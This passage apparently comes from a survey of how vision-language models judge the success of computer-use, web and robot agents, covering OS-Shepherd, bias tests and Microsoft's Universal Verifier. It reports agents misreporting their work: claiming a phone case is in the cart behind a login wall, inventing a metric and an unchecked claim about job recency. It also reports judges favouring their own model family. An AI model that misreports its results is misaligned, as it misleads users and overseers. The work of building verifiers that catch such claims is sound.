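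With Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA scored 70.4% on the hard set, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary OSReward judge. Balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%, so most of that gain came from rejecting more runs on a set full of failures. On the full set, balanced accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.3%. The benefit was clearer with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where accuracy on the hard set reached 73.1% and balanced accuracy rose from 61.6% to 69.2%, about level with a single verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per OSReward recording, around ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

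### OS-Shepherd, a cheaper judge

The best judges are expensive to use in training. Sun, Cheng and colleagues consider a modest reinforcement-learning run of 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. The run would need 51,200 verdicts. At that volume, GPT-5.5 would cost about $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 about $4,000.

They therefore trained two smaller judges, called OS-Shepherd, starting from the open models Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B. The labels came from other judges instead of people:

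1. Several strong VLMs judged a large collection of agent runs, with different numbers of screenshots.
2. The team kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed.
3. OS-Shepherd learned from 96,600 examples to reproduce the agreed verdict together with one judge's written reasoning, by default that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.
4. Reinforcement learning followed on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. A verdict that matched the agreed label earned a reward of 1, and a wrong verdict in the correct format earned 0.1.

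Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a related idea in *CUARewardBench*, an earlier benchmark of desktop judges, requiring unanimous verdicts across several prompts to make a judge's acceptances more reliable. Unlike a majority vote, a unanimity rule can leave doubtful cases undecided, and someone building a training set can discard those without much harm.

Training greatly reduced the smaller model's over-acceptance. On the full set, its failure recall rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. On the hard set, failure recall rose from 14.1% to 57.6%. The team reports that the first stage of training produced most of the accuracy gain. Reinforcement learning mainly made the judge stricter, raising failure recall but losing some success recall.

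The next table compares the 9B model with other judges. The cost is for judging the full set once, and the other figures are percentages:

| Judge | Cost | Full set: accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Hard set: accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
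| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | $1.36 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 55.9 |

OS-Shepherd-9B costs 30 to 60 times less than the two best judges and comes within 4 points of them on the full set. Producing the 51,200 verdicts with it would cost about $68. The team also says that it beats every similarly priced judge on the hard set, which is true of accuracy, but they warn that accuracy is misleading on a set where 70% of the runs are failures. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both have slightly higher balanced accuracy. The gaps on the hard set are small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't show that OS-Shepherd is better than these models at telling successes from failures. It is stricter, which may suit training, and anyone can run it on their own hardware.

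The larger version is only slightly better, with 85.6% accuracy on the full set and 62.7% on the hard set. OS-Copilot's developers caution on the model's page, *OS Shepherd 35B A3B*, that it may still miss fine visual failures. The reinforcement learning did not change the part of the model that processes images.

### Can agreement remove a shared error?

Keeping only the runs that judges agree on removes errors they don't share. Suppose three judges examine 1,000 failed runs. All three wrongly accept 40, all three correctly reject 840, and they disagree about the other 120. Discarding the disagreements leaves 880 runs, of which 40 (4.5%) have the wrong label. A single judge that accepted those 40 and half of the disputed runs would mislabel 100 of the 1,000 (10%). The filter more than halves the error rate, but it keeps all 40 failures that the three judges wrongly accepted.

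The reinforcement-learning stage can't correct those labels because it uses them to calculate the reward. If all the labelling judges had accepted an unsaved spreadsheet, OS-Shepherd would earn the full reward for accepting it too. The false successes it trained on were ones that strong judges had already recognised as failures.

OS-Shepherd's results fit this account. Its two versions reject 57.6% and 60.1% of the hard failures. This is close to the 61.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning they mostly learned to imitate, and well below the 69.7% of Claude Opus 4.8. Training brought a very lenient model up to roughly the level of a strong one, but there is no sign that it overcame the errors strong judges share. Having people label a random sample of the runs that every judge accepted would show how many of these errors remain in the training data.

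When judges make the same error because the recording lacks the deciding fact, adding another judge of that recording won't help, but giving a judge access to the machine might. Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on machines in the state the agent left them, where it could read files and databases. A judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted 15.4% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld. VeriCUA accepted 7.7% and 13.9%. Some of those acceptances may be correct, since Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's own scripts. VeriCUA also left 18% of the AndroidWorld runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs undecided, and the acceptance rates above count these as rejections.

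## Testing whether a verdict depends on the image, the order or the wording

Comparing verdicts with human labels shows how often a judge is wrong, but not what its verdicts depend on. To find that out, researchers change one input and check whether the verdict changes. Some changes, such as removing the goal the agent was supposed to reach, should alter the verdict, while others, such as showing two candidates in the opposite order, should not. A judge that always answers "success" would be perfectly stable, so stability means little unless the verdict also changes when the outcome does.

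### Taking the image away

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines a judge's image reliance score as its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The study measured this for six models on pairs of written answers to questions about images, where the judge has to pick the answer people preferred. (OSReward's input tests always left at least one screenshot.)

On the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, including the image raised every model's score by less than 3 points. GPT-4o, for example, scored 65.5% without the image and 66.5% with it. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the gains were below 5 points.

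The judges relied heavily on informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. In one case, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One was correct that the picture doesn't show the name, and the other gave an invented name. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model gave the correct answer when asked directly.

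To measure informativeness bias, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. The bias is a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o had accuracies of 85.3% and 26.3%, a gap of 59.0 points. Gaps in the main comparison ranged from 40.6 to 59.0 points. A preference for longer answers explains only part of the bias, because GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points on pairs of similar length.

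People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a rule that always chose it would be about as accurate as the best judge in the study (67.6%). The judges' low reliance on the image is therefore partly a result of the test, since the image can't add much when the text is usually enough to identify the preferred answer. The image helped more on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

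The study's correction method, BIRCH, has three steps:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and corrects or removes unsupported claims.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with that text.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its accuracy on pairs where informativeness misleads the judge from 26.3% to 45.3%. A simpler method, in which the judge first wrote its own answer as the reference, lowered overall accuracy to 65.1% because the judge rejected correct details that its answer lacked. BIRCH takes about twice as long as ordinary judging, and the judge can still leave a false but detailed claim in the reference text.

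These judges compare written answers about an image, so the results apply to verdicts on outcomes only by analogy. An agent's confident report might mislead a judge as a detailed wrong answer does, but the study didn't test that. Reliance on the image also varies a lot. Screenshots of web pages barely helped GPT-4.1 in *WebDevJudge* but clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in *ArtifactsBench*.

Removing the image requires one extra verdict per item and reveals which judges rely on the text alone. A judge that passes this test may still misread the image.

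### Changing the outcome and keeping the actions

GridWM-Judge, the benchmark presented in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tests whether judges notice when a success becomes a failure. It uses MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds where an agent moves between rooms, picks up keys and opens doors. The benchmark creates each matched pair of runs as follows:

1. A planner finds a sequence of actions that completes the task.
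2. A program makes one small change to the world, such as removing the goal.
3. The simulator replays the same actions and confirms that they now fail.

In one world, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. If the two objects there are swapped, choosing the same side is wrong. A similar test for the phone-case task could add a cheaper opaque case to the shop and replay the agent's clicks. The cart page would look the same, but the purchase would fail the task.

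The benchmark has five tasks: describing a single frame, tracking an object through a run, predicting the next frame after an action, judging runs shown in different ways, and judging the matched successes and failures. In the last task, the judge also sees a successful reference run and has to work out the goal from it.

Ten models took the main tests. Four of them also judged a larger set of 432 matched pairs, with these results in percent:

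| Judge | Accepted the success | Rejected the failure | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping a coin for each verdict would get both right in 25% of pairs, so GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly everything here, although it was one of the more lenient judges in OSReward. A model's leniency can evidently depend on the task and the prompt.

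The larger set matters because the original matched test had only 12 pairs per model. Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right on 2 of those 12 pairs, compared with 61.3% on the larger set.

Many of the errors seem to come from reading the pictures or working out the goal. On 98 pairs, the researchers replaced the pictures with written facts about the run that left out the goal and the outcome. The share of pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 46.9% to 76.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 60.2% to 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But stating the goal may not be enough, since GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right on only 31.4% of a separate set of 442 pairs where the prompt stated it.

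The problem extends beyond flat grids to a simulator of furnished 3D rooms, where Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right on at most 47 of 100 pairs and GPT-5.4 on at most 23, depending on the form of the task.

This kind of test exposes judges that give the same verdict whatever happened. It needs no human labels, and generating the 1,202 items of the original benchmark took under four minutes. But it requires an environment that researchers can edit and replay, which rules out old recordings and most real kitchens. The runs are short and tidy, and a program creates the failures, so a judge that notices a missing goal may still accept the plausible near misses that real agents produce.

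### Swapping the candidates

If a judge chooses the first of two images, and again chooses the first after the images are swapped, its choice depends on position. In *TASTE* (2026), a collection of graphic designs with preferences from professional designers, six open VLMs did this on 44% to 87% of pairs. Overall, they agreed with the designers only 51% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

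Less position bias didn't make these judges much more accurate. Qwen3-VL-4B followed position on 77.5% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-32B on 46.3%, but they agreed with the designers at almost the same rate overall (53.0% and 53.6%). The larger model gave the same verdict in both orders more often, but those consistent verdicts were right less often than the smaller model's (56.7% against 63.0%), possibly because the smaller model overcame its bias only on the easiest pairs.

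Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested how models choose among three or four images for 300 prompts. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with the 28% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. The 8B version had almost no preference for the first position, yet reordering still changed its choice on 43% of prompts. Testing for order effects therefore requires showing the judge the same candidates again in a different order, as well as counting how often it picks each position.

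Whether to discard choices that change with the image order depends on the judge. When the 4B judge chose the same image in all three orders, that image was rated well above the average candidate. Its other choices were slightly worse than random. The 8B judge's choices were better than random even when they changed with the order, so discarding them would lose useful decisions. Checking three orders took Seo about three times as long as making a single decision.

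The result of a comparison can also depend on the other candidates. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, had five open judges choose among three good images plus a fourth that the judge itself considered worse than the top two. They tried up to fifty different fourth images for each set, and the choice of fourth image changed the winner in 34% to 46% of sets. With fifty nearly identical copies of one bad image, the winner changed in only 9% to 18% of sets.

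Averaging over several orders didn't solve this. Showing the judge only two images at a time, in both orders, and adding up the strength of its preferences reduced the excess over the near-identical copies from 22–31 percentage points to at most 1.4. However, the number of calls grows quickly with the number of images, and ranking eight this way takes 56 calls instead of one.

Frame order can also affect verdicts on videos and storyboards. GridWM-Judge reversed the frames while keeping their original order identifiable, and this changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of 1,080 comparisons. Mild image noise changed it in 12%. Many of these changes turned wrong verdicts into right ones, so average accuracy moved much less. No single comparison was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

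Stability can also be a bad sign. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, covered 13 models and found that some weak judges were stable because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

### Repeating the run, and scoring one image or two

Running a judge several times on identical input exposes random variation. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, did this five times with Qwen3-VL-8B, once with separate scores for each image and once with a choice between two images. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance:

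| Test set | Separate scores | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| EditScore-Bench | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| ImgEdit | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GEdit-Bench | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The same model also agreed with people more often when it compared two outputs directly than when it scored them separately. On EditScore-Bench, which covers image editing, agreement rose from 58.3% to 83.7% of pairs. The gain was much smaller on a video test, from 57.0% to 61.5%.

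*GenArena* also reports that rankings based on pairs correlated at 0.86 with those of LMArena, a public site where people vote between models, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on separate scores. This is weaker evidence for comparing pairs because it covers only seven models and the judges differed. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the pairs, while GPT-4.1 gave the separate scores, most of which were taken from earlier papers.

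Li and colleagues don't let the judge declare a tie. When they did, it called a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner, and its accuracy on such pairs was 54.9%. Forcing a choice raised this to 83.9%. Random guesses on the former ties would have raised accuracy to about 74%, so roughly a third of the gain reflects the judge's ability to identify winners in pairs it had called ties. To avoid inventing winners, they show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its answers conflict.

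A middle option did help the models that judged agent runs in Andrade and colleagues' study, because a middle verdict counted as a rejection. In *GenArena*'s test, a tie counted as an error whenever people had a preference. Whether to offer a middle option therefore depends on how the user will treat a middle verdict.

Comparing pairs doesn't show whether either image fulfils the instruction. If the prompt asked for a green suitcase and both images show a red one, one of them can still win. Repeating the run won't always expose an error, because a judge can make the same mistake all five times.

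### Changing the wording

*TASTE* asked each question in eight ways. The standard deviation of accuracy on a given criterion was 5 to 6 points, more than these judges' average lead over guessing.

The required form of the answer can matter even more. On 98 matched pairs from GridWM-Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 25.5% of successes and rejected 93.9% of failures when asked for a direct answer. When asked for a structured verdict, it accepted 69.4% of successes and rejected 81.6% of failures. GPT-5.4 shifted the other way when asked for a structured rationale, with acceptance of successes falling from 82.7% to 44.9% and rejection of failures rising from 54.1% to 87.8%. The share of pairs on which GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right barely changed, so the new prompt mainly made it stricter. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

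Each new wording requires another full run of the judge. A judge may also pass a rewording test because the question hardly affects its answer. *VisionQ* (2026), a test of judges that compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, checks for this by changing the criterion the judge is given. For two untrained models, accuracy changed by no more than 3.2 points. Such a small change is a problem if the two criteria usually favour different outputs, but is expected if the same output tends to win on both.

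Training a judge for the task reduced its position bias and made it rely more on the images, but no more on the criterion. The trained judge responded somewhat more to the criterion when it came before the image, and the difference in accuracy rose from 1.1 to 5.2 points.

### Judging output from the same model family

There is much less evidence on whether visual judges favour outputs from their own model family. Seo cites a 2025 study by Saito and colleagues in which multimodal judges preferred their own captions when checking whether text matched an image. The judges were again assessing text, so the study doesn't show that a judge would favour images or agent runs from a related model.

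Self-preference is also hard to separate from other effects. In Andrade and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the failures of the stronger web agent, which was also built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those failures were probably harder to spot, but a preference for the same model's way of working could have contributed.

A better test would use two judges from different model families and one agent built on each family, with human labels for every run. If one agent's failures are harder to spot, both judges should accept more of them. If each judge is unusually lenient only towards its own family's agent, self-preference is the more likely explanation. Labelling the runs takes more work than swapping or rewording, and the test would still miss any bias that the two families share.

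## Building a judge for web tasks: the Universal Verifier

A run on a live website can produce a hundred screenshots, and only one may show that the agent failed. Since 2024, judges of web agents have differed mainly in how they search for that screenshot and how much they rely on the agent's own final answer.

### Which evidence reaches the judge

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built an early judge of this kind for a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. GPT-4V receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the list of actions. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.51) when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.70) when it saw all of them.

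The judge is prompted to trust a screenshot over the final answer when the two conflict, but to believe anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. This is risky because an agent can pass by inventing a plausible fact. *An Illusion of Progress?* names invented answers as a main reason this judge accepted failed runs. In one such answer, an agent claimed the jobs it listed were the most recent, although it had never sorted them by date.

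He and colleagues also found signs of self-preference. They built their agent on three models and had each model judge all the runs. Every judge gave the highest success rate to the agent built on its own model. The Claude 3 Opus agent ranked first when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but last when GPT-4V or GPT-4o was. Without human labels for all three agents, it isn't clear how large each judge's bias was.

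*An Illusion of Progress?* introduced a benchmark called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and a judge called WebJudge that works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points stated in the task.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. It gives a verdict based on the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions.

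WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others include made-up information in theirs. With both using o4-mini, WebJudge matched human judgments 85.7% of the time and WebVoyager's evaluator 78.7%. WebJudge was also more reliable on long runs.

However, WebJudge can miss errors because it ignores the agent's answer. One task, for example, asks for an estimate of the federal income tax on $158,500. WebJudge can check that the right figure appeared on the screen, but not that the agent reported it to the user.

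WebJudge's prompt is also strict about method. If a task uses a word like "cheapest", the agent must use the site's sort function, and a filter for two or more beds doesn't satisfy a request for exactly two. An agent that found the cheapest phone case by reading through five pages of them without sorting would probably fail.

The Universal Verifier, which a team from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* in April 2026, reads both the actions and the final answer. It chooses screenshots separately for each criterion in a rubric:

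| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Final answer | Model calls for 47 screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | All, up to a limit | No | Yes | 1 |
| WebJudge | Most relevant to the task | Yes | No | 49 |
| Universal Verifier | Most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | 65 |

### How the Universal Verifier works

For each run, the Universal Verifier goes through these steps:

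1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone and assigns points to each criterion.
2. It scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions and answer.
3. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion.
4. It takes the highest-rated screenshots for each criterion and writes down what they show.
5. It drops criteria that turned out not to apply, and checks the rubric's assumptions against what the website really offered.
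6. It scores the rubric again with this visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
7. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
8. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
9. It classifies any failures and finds the step where each one happened.

One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Of the run's 14 screenshots, the ninth and tenth were the most relevant to identifying the product, and the last was the most relevant to the purchase. A judge given only the last one could not have checked whether the agent had chosen the face wash the magazine recommended.

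The verifier scores the rubric twice because a model that can see the screenshots may fill gaps in the agent's answer without noticing. The first score is based on text alone and shows what the agent itself established. The second uses the screenshots and can expose false claims, even small ones. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard metric by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

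Unlike WebVoyager's evaluator, the Universal Verifier treats a claim with no supporting evidence as a failure. But it allows reasonable inferences from absence. For example, if no page shows a way to book online, the agent may report that the business doesn't offer online booking.

The check for side effects covers mistakes that a rubric written in advance is unlikely to mention. For example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put a sensor in the cart.

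### A good attempt that ends at a login wall

The verifier gives a *process score* for how well the agent worked and a yes-or-no *outcome verdict* on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. When the team needs to turn this score into a yes or no, they count 0.8 or higher as a success.

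Suppose the rubric for the phone case gives 3 points for reaching the right category, 4 for choosing the cheapest opaque case and 3 for adding it to the cart. The agent finds the right case, but the shop demands a login before anyone can add it, and the user has provided no password. The results depend on what the agent does next:

| What the agent does | Process score | Outcome verdict |
|---|---|---|
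| Reports the login wall and stops | 10/10 | Failure |
| Claims that the case is in the cart | 7/10 | Failure |
| Finds a way to continue as a guest and adds the case | 10/10 | Success |

The user has no phone case in either of the first two runs, so a benchmark should count both as failures. The process score distinguishes lying from reporting the problem honestly, whereas training on the outcome verdict alone would reward both equally.

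The process score is harder to judge because it requires deciding whether the website blocked the agent or the agent gave up too soon. The verifier's rules excuse login walls and sold-out products, but not giving up after a single failed attempt. People agreed with each other less about the process (kappa of 0.45) than about the outcome (0.57).

### Rubrics that penalise the wrong things

The team attributes roughly half of the verifier's improvement in kappa to better rubrics, and describes several problems with the early ones.

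Some criteria had no basis in the user's request. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. The early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9, which counted as a failure. Without those three criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6, a success.

Other rubrics deducted points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake (10 letters) instead of Kirkpatrick (11). An early rubric could have deducted points for choosing the wrong singer and again for reporting the wrong singer's net worth. The improved verifier deducts points only for the choice, because the agent did look up the singer it chose. The verifier still marks the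 outcome as a failure because the user got the wrong answer.

Some criteria should count only under certain conditions. One user asked what a window seat would cost on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, and asked to be told if there were no flights on the requested dates. The rubric gives 9 points for searching and checking availability, and 4 for reporting the price if a direct flight exists. Direct flights did exist, and the agent earned 10 of the 13 points. If there had been none, the price criterion would not have counted, and an agent that correctly reported the lack of flights could have earned 9 out of 9.

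Early versions also wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, which produced criteria that matched whatever the agent had done. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric before it sees the run. Andrade and colleagues' two-step prompt similarly has the model describe the task before it sees the run.

Sun and colleagues' system, VeriCUA, instead inspects the machine or the recording before it writes a rubric, because the instruction may not specify where to find the result. An instruction to save a note, for example, doesn't specify where the app keeps its notes. Inspecting first could let the agent's behaviour influence the criteria again, so every mandatory requirement must follow from the instruction. VeriCUA uses what it finds only to interpret those requirements and decide where to look. Neither study compares the two approaches on the same runs.

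A judge with good criteria can still be wrong if it misses evidence. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined runs that the original judge for WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, had marked as failures. In about 42% of the wrong rejections, the agent had read evidence from the page's underlying structure that wasn't visible in the judge's screenshots. In another 37%, the judge read the screenshots incompletely. Most of the rest were caused by invented requirements and misapplied rules.

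### How much of the improvement comes from the model

Shortly before the Universal Verifier appeared, *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) recommended that people label web runs by hand until an automatic judge had passed more rigorous validation, citing 20–40% disagreement between automatic judges and people.

The Microsoft team tested its verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. The benchmark contains 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs on WebTailBench tasks, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the 106 on Online-Mind2Web tasks.

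The headline comparison on the in-house set gives each judge its usual model. WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-4o accepted 45% of failed runs, WebJudge with o4-mini accepted 22%, and the Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 accepted 1%. The difference in models makes this comparison unfair, but the team also ran the older judges with GPT-5.2 and the Universal Verifier with the older models. These are the outcome results on the in-house set:

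| Model | Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's evaluator | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's evaluator | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

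With the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either older design, so the design clearly helps. Upgrading the older judges to GPT-5.2 mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. But the Universal Verifier's near-zero rate of accepting failures also depends on the newer model, since with GPT-4o it still accepted 36% of them. The team's conclusion that the gains come from the design and not the model is therefore only partly right.

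The verifier also rejects about a third of real successes. This strictness may suit systems like the one *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) describes, where verifiers check demonstrations for a training set, but in a benchmark it makes agents look worse than they are.

The design's advantage is less certain on the Browserbase set. With their usual models, the older judges accepted 60% and 40% of failures, compared with 8% for the Universal Verifier. When WebVoyager's evaluator also used GPT-5.2, it accepted 28% of failures and rejected 18% of successes, compared with 8% and 31% for the Universal Verifier. Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, is 0.54 for WebVoyager's evaluator and 0.61 for the Universal Verifier. The published rates imply that the set contains only about 17 successes, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

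The gap in kappa is much wider, 0.58 for the stricter judge against 0.36 for the older one, because most of these runs failed and a strict judge scores higher on kappa when failures are common. The stricter judge is still the better choice for filtering runs like these, since about 62% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with about 36% for the older judge.

Rates from other papers may not be comparable even when they have the same name. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 4.7% false positives for a judge modelled on WebJudge, but it divides the 7 wrongly accepted runs by all 150 runs, including the successful ones. The rates above divide by failed runs only.

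### Thirty-two rounds of design

The lead author developed the verifier over three weeks and 32 rounds of changes, checking each version against the in-house labels. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The team then gave the same job to an AI research agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Its version levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day.

The agent started with some 3,000 lines of existing code and the main design principles, but the team had deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts. The agent mostly made small, cautious edits, such as adjusting thresholds or rewording a rule to fix a particular error. The human author was better at finding general rules. For instance, after seeing the verifier fail many runs over minor flaws, the author told it to separate these from serious ones.

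The agent did improve the verifier when it started from the human's best version. Its most effective change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If a run earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to identify a specific serious problem before marking it a failure.

The peak kappa of 0.7 is probably a little too high. Identical prompts produced kappas between 0.64 and 0.71 when repeated, so choosing the best of many versions tends to favour lucky results. The author also used the same 140 runs to develop and test the verifier. The experts who labelled those runs followed the verifier's guidelines, so part of the agreement may come from a shared definition of success.

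### Labels before and after people saw the verdict

The Browserbase labels offer a more independent test, but only in part. Two annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, although they did see its unscored rubric. They then saw its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The team published the verifier's outcome results for both sets of labels:

| | Blind labels | Labels after seeing the verdict |
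|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 91% |
| Failures accepted | 5% | 4% |
| Successes rejected | 62% | 35% |
| Kappa, verifier with people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, annotators with each other | 0.57 | 0.53 |

About one in six outcome judgments changed. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict, and 31 of those were from success to failure. The published rates imply that people first counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes, and later about 17. The verifier correctly accepted about 11 in both cases. Its success recall rose because people withdrew success labels.

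Some of these changes were probably corrections. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator at first accepted the run. The verifier found a cheaper car in the filtered results that the annotator had missed.

But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, especially when they see no argument for the other side. This would inflate their agreement with the verifier even if the verifier were wrong. To measure the effect, new annotators could judge the disputed runs after reading equally detailed arguments for both verdicts, without knowing which one the verifier gave.

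The team reports that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That claim compares the verifier's kappa of 0.58 on the later labels with 0.53–0.57 between annotators. On the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39. Its raw agreement with people was still 79%, close to the 80% between people, but much of that agreement came from runs that had plainly failed.

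The comparison with the older judges on this set also uses the later labels, which had moved towards the Universal Verifier's verdicts. The Universal Verifier's J was 0.33 on the blind labels, but the team doesn't report how the older judges did on them, so it is unclear whether the Universal Verifier would still score higher.

### Scripts and expert labels can be wrong too

Programmatic checkers don't avoid these problems either. In AgentRewardBench, the set of web runs that Lù and colleagues had experts label, the scripts overlooked many successes, and this can change which agent looks best. The table shows success rates on WebArena, in percent:

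| Model behind the agent | Experts | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 |

The experts rated GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the script's scores put it four points behind. Scripts were more reliable on WorkArena, a set of office tasks, where they accepted 91.9% of successful attempts and no failed ones.

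Like the scripts, WebJudge with o4-mini was usually right when it passed a run but rejected about half of the successful runs. Across all of AgentRewardBench, its precision was 82.0%, compared with less than 70% for the judges that Lù and colleagues had tested, but it passed only 47.8% of the successes. With GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7% and it passed 71.2% of the successes.

The expert labels are also open to dispute. A member of the Universal Verifier team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small and the reviewer wasn't independent, but if even half of those objections are right, some of the judges' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels.

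These disagreements make a large difference to published scores. The WebVoyager benchmark's own evaluator gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9% on nearly the same runs. The true rate is probably in between, since WebVoyager's evaluator tends to accept failures and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

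## Judging robot attempts from video

A robot normally leaves only video of its attempt, while a web agent leaves a log of its clicks and keystrokes and usually a written answer. The judge of a robot attempt therefore can't be misled by a confident claim of success, but it has to work out from the video whether the gripper closed on an object.

Adding a written account of the attempt can make the model's judgment worse. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* describes a two-armed robot that should pass a pen from its left arm to its right and then put it on a blue plate. The right arm never takes the pen, and a Qwen model detected this when given only the frames. When the researchers added a false log entry reporting success, the same model cited the log and judged that the robot was making progress.

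The camera limits what any judge can determine from video alone. One camera gives little sense of depth, so a toy held just above a towel looks much like one resting on it. A gripper can hide the object it is supposed to be holding, and a peg that stops just short of its hole can look fully inserted. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 clips from public robot collections, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. A better model can't settle such cases from the same recording, though a second camera or a force sensor might.

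### Fourteen sources of robot attempts

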